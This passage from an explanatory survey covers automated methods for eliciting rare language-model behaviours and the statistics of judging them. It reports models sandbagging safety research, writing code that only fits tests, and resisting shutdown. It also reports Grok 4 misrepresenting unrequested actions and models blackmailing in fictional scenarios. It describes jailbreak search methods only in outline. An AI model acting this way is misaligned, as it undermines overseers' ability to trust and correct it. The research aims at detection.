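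With a budget of 1,000 replies, the searcher could try 1,000 scenarios once each, or write 100 scenarios and revise each nine times. Trying more scenarios helps when the behaviour depends on a situation the searcher has not yet tried, while revising helps when the scores show which changes bring a prompt closer to triggering the behaviour. The tester also has to choose how many replies to draw for each prompt. If a prompt triggers the behaviour 10% of the time, a single reply will miss it 90% of the time. Ten replies would reveal it at least once 65% of the time, but they use ten times as much of the budget.

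Researchers can show the searching model all its earlier attempts, only the best few, or a summary of what worked. A full history helps the model avoid repeating failures. But long transcripts soon exceed its context window, and one early success can lead it to base every later prompt on the same idea. Running separate searches that do not share results reduces this risk, as restarts do in gradient-guided search.

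### Bloom measures a behaviour the tester can name

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released two open-source tools for this work, Bloom and Petri. It argues that hand-written evaluations take too long to develop and can become obsolete, such as when they leak into the training data of new models.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tests a model for a described behaviour in four stages. Its input is a configuration file, called a seed, that contains the description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, the choice of models and other settings. A language model first writes an account of the behaviour and how it might arise. It then invents scenarios, including the system prompt and the simulated user. Next, it holds the conversations with the target model, making up the results of any tools the target uses, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches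 its maximum length. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a second judge model writes a report on the whole set.

The main output is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. It applies to a set of scenarios, whereas Jones and colleagues' elicitation probability applies to a single prompt.

Bloom runs only part of the loop above. The searcher adapts its messages within a conversation, but the result of one scenario does not affect the next. Other researchers have since added revision between rounds.

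Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, resisting shutdown, favouring their own work when acting as judges, and sabotage. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in all. Designing and generating the tests took only a few days. In the sabotage tests, the system prompt told the target model to carry out a secret harmful task, so the resulting rates measure whether a model can and will follow such an order, not how often it would sabotage a task unprompted.

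To check that the rates are meaningful, the team instructed Claude models to show ten quirks and hid those instructions from the judge and from the model running the conversations. Bloom clearly separated the instructed models from the ordinary ones on nine quirks. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often as the instructed one. This was a fairly easy test because Bloom started from the same description the team had used to instruct the model. The result is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour someone has described, but little evidence that it can find an unknown one.

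In the second judge's reports on the ordinary Claude models, one model secretly did poor work on AI safety research in 14% of scenarios. Another result was a 42% rate of writing code that merely fits the test cases. Like other red-teaming results, these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, and they are also imprecise. With 50 conversations, 14% is seven transcripts, so the true rate in such scenarios could plausibly be from about 7% to 26%. Even an instructed behaviour did not always appear. A model told to show a quirk called "contextual optimism" scored between 7 and 9 in only 24% of conversations.

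The rates also depend on the searcher. Gupta and colleagues had four models run conversations from the same scenarios. One quirk made the target model peppier as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the quirky model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one. With the other searchers, the difference was about six points. A tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk had almost no effect.

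The searcher's reasoning effort can even affect which target model looks worse. The team ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured their own work, then repeated the ranking under different settings. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 for conversation length, but only 0.38 for the searcher's reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every ranking, while the other three changed places. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise reporting a Bloom result together with its seed.

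Putting more pressure on the target model did not always produce more hits. Longer conversations tended to reduce self-favouring choices because the model had a chance to take back its first answer. More forceful or manipulative messages did not produce more hits either.

The team also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Results were steady for scenarios with very high or very low average scores but varied a lot for those in the middle. This is partly because an average close to 1 or 10 leaves little room for variation. Still, it suggests that a few extra replies are most informative for the scenarios in the middle.

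Noise in the judge's scores is a separate problem, especially for a searcher that builds on its best-scoring prompt. When judges scored the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, but GPT-5's scores varied considerably. With a judge like GPT-5, the best prompt in a batch may have scored highest by chance, so it is worth rescoring the top transcripts before revising their prompts.

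### Petri explores more broadly

Petri takes a set of seed instructions, each describing a situation to set up or something to investigate. A searcher, which Anthropic calls the auditor, plays the users and tools in a conversation with the target model. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different message, or write the opening words of the target model's reply itself. These features let Petri adapt more than Bloom does. However, when the auditor writes the opening, a hit may be a reply that the target model would rarely have started by itself.

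The output is a set of transcripts with summaries and scores for many kinds of behaviour, so a tester may notice something the seed did not mention. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every target model, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judge models scored each transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per behaviour for each target. Using three judges reduces the effect of one judge's mistakes, but the transcripts still come from only 181 different seeds.

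Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results among the models tested in January 2026. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. The researchers read its transcripts and found that it repeatedly took actions nobody had requested, then misrepresented those actions when the user asked about them.

Petri's scores run from 0 to 1, but they don't measure how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that their absolute size depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. Suppose a model deceives the user in half of the situations that give it a reason to, and in no others. It will deceive in 5% of the transcripts if 10% of the seeds give it a reason, and in 20% if 40% do. Comparing two models on the same seeds avoids this problem, though the result may still depend on the choice of seeds.

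Making the tests more realistic can also lower the scores. Anthropic rewrote many seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target model sees them. Among Claude models, the rate at which the target recognised a test fell by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some of them had missed the opportunity, which now came later and among more routine material. A lower score after such a change therefore does not necessarily mean that the model behaves better.

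### WeirdChat's two searches

Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce used automated search to build the WeirdChat catalogue. They looked only for behaviours that a single user message can bring out. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two Qwen3.6 models.

The team used two kinds of search. One had white-box access to the target model and evolved prompts towards a chosen behaviour. The other had only black-box access, and generated and tested a large number of prompts. A judge model decided which replies were hits, using a detailed rubric that the team refined with human labels.

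The team then grouped similar successful prompts into the catalogue's roughly 1,300 patterns. They sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behaviour appears, and the rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%. The catalogue contains over 175,000 transcripts, or about 135 for each pattern. Another language model ranked the patterns by how surprising or dangerous they were.

Many of the prompts look ordinary. A question about cleaning kitchen tiles led one model to make a sexual advance, and a request for a ritual to seal a friendship led another to recommend self-harm. Other models invented a name for the user, denied being an AI or claimed to have a physical body.

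The catalogue's rates apply only to the prompts that the searches found. If one user message in a million fits a pattern and the behaviour appears in 1% of replies to those messages, that pattern would produce the behaviour once in 100 million messages. The number of patterns depends on how hard the team searched and how finely it grouped the prompts, so it does not show which model is safest. Patterns with rates far below 1% may be missing because a search that draws only a few replies to each prompt would seldom find them.

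### Looking beyond what the searcher can imagine

A searcher can test only the situations it comes up with, and a judge given a description of one behaviour may overlook everything else. For example, several GPT-5 models habitually mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, according to *rare llm behaviours*, a list on the forum LessWrong. A tester could now describe this habit to Bloom in a sentence, but hardly anyone would have thought to look for it before people noticed it. People who write seeds are also limited to the situations they think of. Anthropic's team spends most of its seed-writing time brainstorming, and draws on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues.

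One remedy is to ask the model for more variety. Bloom has a diversity setting that controls how many separate ideas a set of scenarios contains. At 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten ideas and four variations on each. A higher setting covers more situations, but the same model still writes them all. Developers who train a model to do the searching can also reward it for writing prompts that differ from its earlier ones.

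Using several searchers helps because they tend to write different prompts. When Gupta and colleagues asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. Giving the searcher examples of charged questions produced more questions from both ends of the political spectrum. So even a small choice in the set-up can determine which part of the input space a search covers.

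Real use can supply ideas that neither people nor models would invent. *TraceDance* (2026) starts from about 250,000 recorded sessions of Claude Code and OpenClaw, two programs that let language models carry out tasks on a computer. The researchers set aside 20,000 sessions to find behaviours to test. A fast model picked out possible misbehaviour, a stronger model grouped similar cases, and the researchers chose recurring kinds that they could locate in the session records. They kept 28 families of behaviour for testing, including saying that tests had passed without running them and repeating a failed action unchanged.

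This method is more likely to find problems that are already fairly common. A behaviour that occurs in one session in 100,000 has about an 18% chance of appearing at all in 20,000 sessions, and a single case would not count as recurring. Real sessions are therefore more useful as starting points for a guided search than as a complete list of what to look for.

A tester can also start a search without naming a behaviour to look for. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) quotes seeds under which the auditor looks for anything unexpected by acting as strangely as possible, such as by switching languages or changing roles without explanation. The researchers left these seeds out of their study of realism because the strangeness was intentional. Such prompts may expose failures that sensible scenarios miss, but the tester still has to check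 whether those failures also occur in normal use.

Another approach is to gather observations before defining the behaviour. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), a baseline auditor receives a subject area and the results of its earlier probes, then writes a ranked list of hypotheses, each stating what kind of question leads to what kind of reply. This makes a vague impression testable, but an auditor that proposes many hypotheses will also produce false alarms.

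Suppose an auditor proposes 200 hypotheses, of which ten are true, and the test wrongly accepts 5% of the false ones. Even if all ten true hypotheses pass, so will about 9.5 false ones, and nearly half of the reported findings will be wrong. The false discovery rate is the expected share of wrong findings among those reported. The standard way to limit it to a chosen level q is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m hypotheses by p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least as strong if the proposed behaviour were absent, with the smallest first. It then finds the largest k for which

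p_k ≤ kq/m,

where p_k is the k-th smallest p-value, and accepts the first k hypotheses. With 200 hypotheses and q at 10%, accepting ten requires the tenth p-value to be at most 0.005. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and the auditor has to run them on new replies, because it wrote the hypotheses to fit the old ones.

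## Training a searcher by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains the searcher on the results of its own prompts. The searcher writes a prompt, the target model replies, and the judge's score of the reply becomes the reward for that prompt. Training then changes the searcher's weights so that prompts with high rewards become more likely. The target model's weights stay fixed, unlike in methods that train the target itself to reveal a behaviour. A language model that is only instructed to search also keeps its own weights fixed, so it can use earlier results only while they fit in its context window. After training, the tester can draw as many prompts from the searcher as needed.

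### From a score to a change in the weights

Let π(x) be the probability that the searcher writes prompt x, and R(x) the reward for that prompt. Training aims to raise the average reward, J = Σ π(x)R(x). Only π depends on the searcher's weights, and the gradient of π(x) equals π(x) times the gradient of log π(x). Therefore

∇J = Σ π(x) R(x) ∇log π(x),

which is the average of R(x)∇log π(x) over the prompts that the searcher writes. The program estimates this average from a batch of prompts. To reduce noise, it usually first subtracts a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward in the batch.

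Suppose one prompt in a batch of 64 scores 1 and the rest score 0. The average score is about 0.016. The successful prompt gets a weight of +0.984, so training makes it and similar prompts more likely. Each of the others gets a weight of −0.016 and becomes slightly less likely.

Gradient-guided search also follows a derivative, but it differentiates the target model's score with respect to the prompt's tokens. This requires white-box access, and every step from the prompt to the score has to be differentiable. Reinforcement learning differentiates only the searcher's own log probabilities and treats the reward as a number, so the target model can be a black box, its replies can be long, and the judge can be another language model or a person. But a reward carries much less information than a single gradient, which estimates the effect of every possible token swap. The reward scores the prompt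 as a whole, so it doesn't show which words mattered.

Most programs also penalise the searcher for moving too far from the language model it started as. This helps keep the prompts readable, as they were in Wichers and colleagues' comparison with gradient-guided search.

The idea dates from 2022, when Perez and colleagues used one language model to write prompts that would draw harmful replies from another. They tried several methods, including reinforcement learning, according to *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). Later researchers tried to make the prompts varied as well as effective. Wichers and colleagues found in their tests that the 2022 method produced repetitive prompts.

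### Sparse rewards

Training can't begin until some prompts score better than others. If the searcher's prompts produce a hit once in 100,000 tries, and each update uses 1,000 tries, the chance that an update contains any hit is

1 − (1 − 10^-5)^1000 ≈ 1%.

In about 99 updates out of 100, every reward is zero. Every prompt's reward then equals the batch average, so the update contains no information about which prompts are better. This is the sparse-reward problem, and smaller batches make it worse. Burzyński and colleagues trained searchers for single behaviours with 64 prompts per update for 400 updates. At a hit rate of 1 in 100,000, a run of that size would have a 23% chance of containing at least one hit.

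The searcher may also learn to repeat its first hit with small changes and stop trying anything else, because that hit is the only prompt that training has rewarded. Remedies for sparse rewards therefore have to give the searcher some signal before the first hit and keep it exploring afterwards.

### Investigator agents and the supervised start

One remedy is to start with a searcher that already writes promising prompts. Finding a prompt that leads to a given reply is hard, but recording the target model's reply to a given prompt is easy. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, therefore gave the target model prompts, recorded its replies, and trained the searcher to produce the prompt from the reply. Their training has four steps.

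1. Take a large collection of ordinary prompts and record the target model's most likely reply to each.
2. Train the searcher on these pairs in reverse, so that it predicts the prompt from the reply.
3. Choose the replies to search for, have the searcher write several prompts for each, and train it to prefer those that make the reply more likely.
4. Repeat step 3 with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the searcher would have written.

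In one experiment, step 2 used a million pairs. The resulting searcher wrote prompts on the right subject, but they did not make the desired reply especially likely.

Step 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse prompts and approximates reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The reward is log p(y | x), the log probability that the target model writes the reply y after the prompt x. A new prompt that raises the probability of the reply from 10^-20 to 10^-18 gets a higher reward, although the tester would never see the reply by sampling. The reward is therefore never sparse, but it requires access to the target model's token probabilities and a fixed reply to aim for.

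When the tester has only a description of the behaviour, Li and colleagues first train a model to write replies that fit it, then train the searcher to find prompts that produce those replies. Training the searcher directly on the judge's scores worked much worse.

### Rewarding novelty

After step 3, the searcher often relied on asking the target model to repeat the desired text. For example, it could get the model to write "over the lazy dog" by asking it to repeat those words. The prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" would also work, but repetition already earns high rewards, so training does not push the searcher to try other prompts.

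Step 4 supplies a reason by changing the reward to

log p(y | x) − λ log π_old(x | y),

where π_old is a weighted average of the earlier searchers and λ sets how much novelty counts. Suppose λ is 0.5. A prompt that the earlier searchers would write with a log probability of −10 gets a bonus of 5, while one with a log probability of −40 gets a bonus of 20. The unfamiliar prompt wins unless it is more than 15 points worse at producing the reply. Li and colleagues show that this procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method of optimisation. They keep the searcher from every round and combine them at the end.

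The steps were tested on 4,096 passages written by Llama 3.1 8B. The scores below are based on log probabilities, so higher is better. The third column gives the best score from several prompts for each passage. Entropy measures how varied the searcher's prompts are.

| Searcher | Average score | Best-prompt score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After preference training | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
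| Four rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

Preference training improved the average score but cut the variety by more than half. The combined searcher had a lower average but the best score in the third column, and that score matters more to a tester who needs only one working prompt. Later rounds produced new approaches, such as opening with a table of relevant facts or with text that the passage would naturally continue.

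How much the training after step 2 helped depended on the task. Li and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B endorse each of 3,600 common misconceptions, using 25 prompts per misconception. The supervised searcher succeeded for 81.7% of them, and the full method for 85.2%. Pooling the prompts from three rounds, 75 per misconception, raised this to 93%. Because the supervised searcher already succeeded so often, the test provides little evidence about rare behaviours. The same model was both target and judge, so a misconception it has learned could affect both the reply and the verdict.

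Preference training produced a much larger gain on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, raising the success rate from 42% to 98%. Greedy coordinate gradient had reached 56% in earlier work, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure is not directly comparable because it was measured against an older model and on a different set of requests.

The supervised examples can also give the searcher tricks that people have already invented. Li and colleagues usually started from WildChat, which may include users' own attempts at jailbreaks. A searcher started this way and trained only against Llama 3.1 8B produced prompts that also worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26% of the requests. When the starting examples came from a wholly synthetic collection of chats, none of the requests succeeded on Claude, but success against Llama stayed at 100%. The transfer to Claude therefore seems to have depended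 a lot on the human examples.

### The propensity bound

In June 2025 Transluce, the organisation behind WeirdChat, published a remedy that doesn't require a fixed reply. It takes replies from a helper model that shows the behaviour often, then calculates how likely the target model would have been to write them. Schwettmann describes this in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* as a way to get a smoother reward for very rare behaviours. For the behaviour of replying in rhyme, the helper could be the target model with an added instruction to rhyme.

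Let p(y | x) be the probability that the target model writes reply y to prompt x, and q(y | x) the same probability for the helper. Let S(x, y) be the judge's score, on a scale where 0 is a clear hit and −100 a complete miss. For a positive number λ, exp(λS) is 1 for a clear hit and close to zero for a bad miss. Its average over the target model's replies,

A(x) = Σ p(y | x) exp(λS(x, y)),

is therefore a hit rate that gives some credit to near misses. Multiplying and dividing by q, as in importance sampling, turns this into an average over the helper's replies:

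A(x) = Σ q(y | x) exp(λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)).

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. So

log A(x) ≥ average of [λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)], for y drawn from q.

The right-hand side is the propensity bound. The program draws a reply from the helper, computes the expression in brackets and uses it as the reward.

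Suppose the helper always rhymes, so S is 0. For a request for an office email, the remaining terms average −40, because the target model would hardly ever write such an email in verse. They average −12 for a birthday message and −9 for a wedding toast. The target model's rate of rhyming is then at least e^-12, about 6 in a million, for the birthday message, and at least e^-9, about 1 in 8,000, for the toast. If the true rates are close to these, 100 ordinary replies to each prompt would almost certainly contain no rhymes, and all three prompts would score zero, but the bound would still rank them.

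If the coefficient λ is too small, training would favour prompts that never lead to rhymes. Suppose that for some prompt the helper ignores its instruction and writes the same plain prose as the target model. The two log probabilities cancel, leaving a reward of −100λ. With λ = 1 that is −100, but with λ = 0.05 it is −5, which is higher than the reward for the wedding toast.

The bound can also be far below the real hit rate. Suppose the helper produces only hits, half of them a tenth as likely under the target model as under the helper, and half a thousandth as likely. If the helper can produce every hit, the hit rate is the average of 0.1 and 0.001, or about 5%, but the bound is only 1%. The bound is exact when the helper produces the target model's own hits in their natural proportions. A higher reward may therefore reflect only a better match between the helper and the prompt, so the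 tester still has to sample replies from the target model to measure the real rate. The method also requires the target model's probabilities for text that another model wrote, so ordinary black-box access isn't enough.

Once the searcher begins to get real hits, replies from the target model become useful. A later version of the method draws one reply from each model, computes both rewards and uses the larger minus log 2. For the target model's own reply, p and q are the same, so the reward is λS. Subtracting log 2 keeps the result a lower bound, because the logarithm of the average of e^a and e^b is at least max(a, b) − log 2 for any numbers a and b.

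Transluce used the bound to train searchers against DeepSeek-V3 and models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5 families, according to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. The searchers had to write realistic prompts. They found previously unknown behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages.

Burzyński and colleagues retested the bound as a reward on two newer open-weight models, using harmful requests that the models normally refuse. The bound almost always failed when they trained a separate searcher for each behaviour, but it beat the alternatives when they trained one searcher on eight behaviours and tested it on 39 others. Training on related behaviours together may help because the easier ones provide the first rewards. In many of the failed runs, the searcher itself kept refusing to write test prompts, so the quality of the reward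 was not the only cause of failure.

The paper's own remedy, Curriculum of Models, keeps the ordinary reward but starts training against a modified version of the target model that shows the behaviour readily. Whenever the average score passes a threshold, the target moves one step closer to the original model. This worked better than the bound for single behaviours but less well for groups. A run cost about $50 for one behaviour and $200 for several. Both methods require a model that shows the behaviour often, so the tester has to know beforehand what to look for.

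Training rewards the searcher whenever the judge records a hit, even if the judge is wrong. For example, an early judge used by Chowdhury and colleagues classified advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm.

### Searching for categories of prompts

Even a readable prompt may be so specific that no user will ever type it. Rahn, Qi and colleagues therefore search for categories of prompts in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026), which came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. A category is a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If many different prompts that fit a description lead to bad replies, users are more likely to run into the problem.

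To build the search, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million public user queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each with ten attributes, such as topic, tone and format. They used these data to train two copies of a small language model, one to write categories and the other to write realistic queries that fit a given category. The target model answers the queries, and a reward model scores how badly each reply breaks a chosen principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The 12 principles come from the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. A category's score is the average over 16 queries.

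Category-Level RL, one of two search methods the team compared, trains the category writer with the policy gradient described above and leaves the query writer unchanged, so the queries remain varied and natural. During training, a category's reward is the highest of its 16 scores. This produced better average scores than training on the average itself, possibly because the highest score gives credit to a category in which only one reply goes wrong.

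Query-Category Iteration does not change any weights. It keeps the five exchanges found so far that were rated as breaking the principle most seriously, and has Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe what their queries have in common. It then tests 240 new queries. If the description has five attributes, 40 queries come from categories with one attribute, 40 from categories with two, and so on up to five, and the remaining 40 come from random categories. Dropping attributes helps show which ones matter. The next description is based on the five worst exchanges overall. The search tends to settle quickly near its starting point, so each run consists of 15 separate searches.

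The baseline tests random categories from the original category writer and keeps the best one. Every method could send 102,400 queries to the target model, enough to test 6,400 categories with 16 queries each. The table shows the best category's score for each of three principles, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4.1 mini. Higher scores mean worse violations, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

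| Principle broken | Random categories | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support for AI supremacy | 1.9 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| No encouragement of illegal acts | −2.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Both guided methods scored higher than random sampling for every model and principle, with gaps of about 3.5 to 9 points in the table. The scores come from a reward model trained on pairs of exchanges, and they are not hit rates. A difference of 4.6 points between two exchanges corresponds to an estimated 99% chance that the higher-scoring one is the worse violation.

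The difference between the two guided methods is much smaller. Reinforcement learning scored higher in seven of the 12 combinations of model and principle, and the prompted method in five, including all four for religious discrimination. Rahn and colleagues ran each method only three times per combination, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. The prompted method is the better choice when the number of queries is limited, because they found that it reaches high scores after fewer queries.

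Random sampling never reached the guided methods' final scores with the same number of queries, so guided search could save many queries, but these results don't show how many. The query budget also leaves out the work of describing 1.4 million queries and training the category writer, the query writer and a reward model for each principle. That work might not be worthwhile for a tester who wants to check one principle on one model, but a developer who tests every new model could reuse most of it.

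Rahn and colleagues measured all 12 principles only on Llama 3.1 8B. They applied the search to seven models in total, but for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 they report examples of what it found instead of a comparison with random sampling.

The measured comparison also allowed queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. To find more surprising failures, the team added a filter that gives such queries the lowest reward. With the filter, the search found that Claude Sonnet 4 often used sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses. Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked about the distant future, and was far more likely to do so if the question was in Chinese and asked for a chronological list. A tester choosing topics by hand would probably not have tried that combination of language and format.

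How often users would see such a failure depends on how common the category is, as with the patterns in WeirdChat. The query writer learned from real queries, which makes its prompts plausible but limits what the search can find. If a trigger is a password that no ordinary user would type, the query writer will almost never produce it, so every category will look equally safe.

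## Checking that a find is real, natural and representative

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the replies that don't show a behaviour, and the behaviour occurs in 1 reply in 100,000. Ten million replies will contain about 100 that show it. Even if the judge catches all of them, it will also flag about 10,000 others, so about 99% of its flags will be false. A flag from this judge is therefore not enough to confirm a behaviour this rare.

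Let p be the hit rate, s the share of hits that the judge flags, and f the share of other replies that it flags by mistake. The share of all replies that it flags is

sp + f(1 − p).

When p is small, f matters far more than s. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and f is also 0.1%, about half of the flags are false. Missing a tenth of the violations would lower the estimate by only about a tenth. The team therefore writes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false flags.

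A tester who knows s and f can solve for the hit rate:

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate s and f from a set of labelled examples. The correction works well when f is small compared with p, but it is unreliable for very rare behaviours. In the opening example, the judge flags 0.101% of replies and f is 0.1%. A tester who measured f as 0.095% would estimate the hit rate at 6 in 100,000, six times the true rate. Measuring f precisely enough to estimate p to within about 10% would take around a billion labelled replies.

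Checking the flagged replies again takes much less work. A second judge with the same error rate would confirm only about 10 of the 10,000 false flags, if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, and a person could then read the remaining 110 replies. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found behaviours on which several judges agreed almost unanimously but people consistently disagreed with them. When all the other judges got a reply wrong, the remaining one usually did too. So people should read at least a sample of the replies that every judge flags.

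### Why search makes false hits more common

A judge's error rate measured on ordinary replies doesn't apply to the output of a guided search. Undirected sampling produces mistaken judgements at the usual rate, but a guided search revises its prompts to get more of whatever scored well, including replies the judge flagged by mistake. In the opening example, a search would produce about 100 false flags before its first real hit. If it revises its prompts to get more replies like those, it will get better at producing false flags.

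*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether automatic judges can tell real hits from false ones, using five methods of drawing harmful replies from four open-weight models. People labelled 6,642 replies that a first judge had flagged, and four other judges scored the same replies. On a balanced set of real and false hits, the four judges did little better than chance. The study left out replies the first judge had rated harmless, including most of the plain refusals, so the result doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. But a tester's list of finds consists of flagged replies, and on those a further automatic judge helped very little.

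One of the five methods tries each request up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the spelling, and succeeds if the judge flags any reply. With so many attempts, a false flag becomes very likely. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after a correction for false flags. The study also followed several searches step by step and found no clear rise in how harmful people considered the replies. It recommends collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has an independent 20% chance of being real, ten flags have an 89% chance of including at least one real hit.

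The WeirdChat judge, Gemma 4 31B, follows a rubric, a series of yes/no questions that leads to a verdict. The judge's mistake about ice on the skin came from a gap in an early rubric. Chowdhury and colleagues report that automated search often exploits such gaps, especially when the behaviour is hard to produce.

A person and a language model worked in rounds to close the gaps in the rubric. In each round, the person read transcripts that the search had found under the current draft and labelled whether each one really showed the behaviour. Where the judge disagreed with the person, the language model revised the rubric to match the human label. The rounds continued until the judge and the person agreed consistently. Because the transcripts came from the search, they showed which loopholes it was using. The process is less suited to finding forms of the behaviour that the rubric misses, since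 the search looks for replies that score well.

A revised rubric also needs testing on transcripts that were not used to revise it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers tuned on 15 examples until it agreed with people 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. In the same project, an optimiser rewrote an AI agent's prompt so that every answer began with a standard passage full of terms the judge scored highly, which raised the scores without improving the answers.

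### Separating a tendency from words the search forced out

A correctly flagged reply may still be due more to the prompt than to the model, as when the searchers that Li and colleagues trained asked the target model to repeat the desired text. Four checks help show whether the model has a tendency of its own.

The easiest check is to send the same prompt again and count how many new replies show the behaviour. Suppose a searcher tries 1,000 prompts once each, and each has a 1% chance of producing the behaviour. About ten prompts will succeed, and each will appear to work every time. New replies will show that the rate is 1%, if the tester leaves out the original hit. Anthropic's CHIVE, a program for explaining odd behaviour, draws 30 replies to each prompt. That is enough to describe a common behaviour, but one with a 1% rate has only a 26% chance of appearing at least once.

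Rewording the prompt shows whether the behaviour depends on the prompt's meaning or on particular words in it. If a request for an office email ends with "make it sing", a reply in rhyme may just be a loose reading of that phrase. The tester can change it to "make it lively" and see whether the rhymes remain. CHIVE tests such edits systematically. Anthropic also asked language models to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, and those with tools for reading the target's activations did no better than one that saw only the transcript, so trying the edit is still the best check. The tester should compare rates over many replies, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings can change a probability by several orders of magnitude.

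The third check matters when the search has altered the target model, for example by steering its activations, adding a system prompt or writing the first words of its reply. The tester removes the alteration and computes the probability that the original model would give the same reply to the user's message. This probability is always tiny for a long text (fifty tokens with a typical probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 10^-26), so the tester compares it with the probabilities of the model's ordinary replies of the same length. If most tokens in a reply have probabilities near 0.3 but one has a probability of 10^-9, the alteration probably forced that token in. The same calculation for the prompt gives a rough idea of whether anyone would type it, and Li and colleagues include the prompt's probability in their searcher's training objective.

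The tester can also run the whole search on a control model that should not have the behaviour, such as a version from before the training under suspicion. If 40 of 500 prompts succeed on the target and 35 of 500 succeed on the control, the search has found nothing specific to the target. Replaying the target's successful prompts on the control isn't enough, because the search fitted those prompts to the target. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, for often lacking control conditions and relying on anecdotes. It draws a parallel with 1970s studies of ape language.

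A behaviour that passes all four checks can still have a cause other than the obvious one. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent might be scheming or confused, and the two call for different remedies. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a real case in which models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

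The reasons a model writes down can also mislead. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which they sometimes blackmail someone. The researchers cut the written reasoning at each sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. Sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone.

### PosteriorBench

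The checks so far apply to one find at a time, so a collection of finds can pass them all and still misrepresent how the behaviour usually looks. PosteriorBench (Xun et al., November 2026) measures how closely the hits from a search method resemble those the model produces by itself.

The genuine hits come from a billion plain replies that the team collected from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 user prompts. A program labelled the replies for seven behaviours: an em dash, a Chinese character, a profanity, a mention of ChatGPT, a mention of goblins, a word repeated at least three times in a row, and phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y". The benchmark consists of 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with hit rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Xun and colleagues kept back 250 genuine hits for each combination to use in scoring.

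A method receives the model and the labelling rule, and uses them to build a sampler that produces hits more often. At least 10% of the sampler's replies must be hits. The benchmark measures computation in inferences. Writing a reply, computing its probability and taking a training step on it each count as one inference. The benchmark doesn't count calls to other models, such as one that writes candidate prompts.

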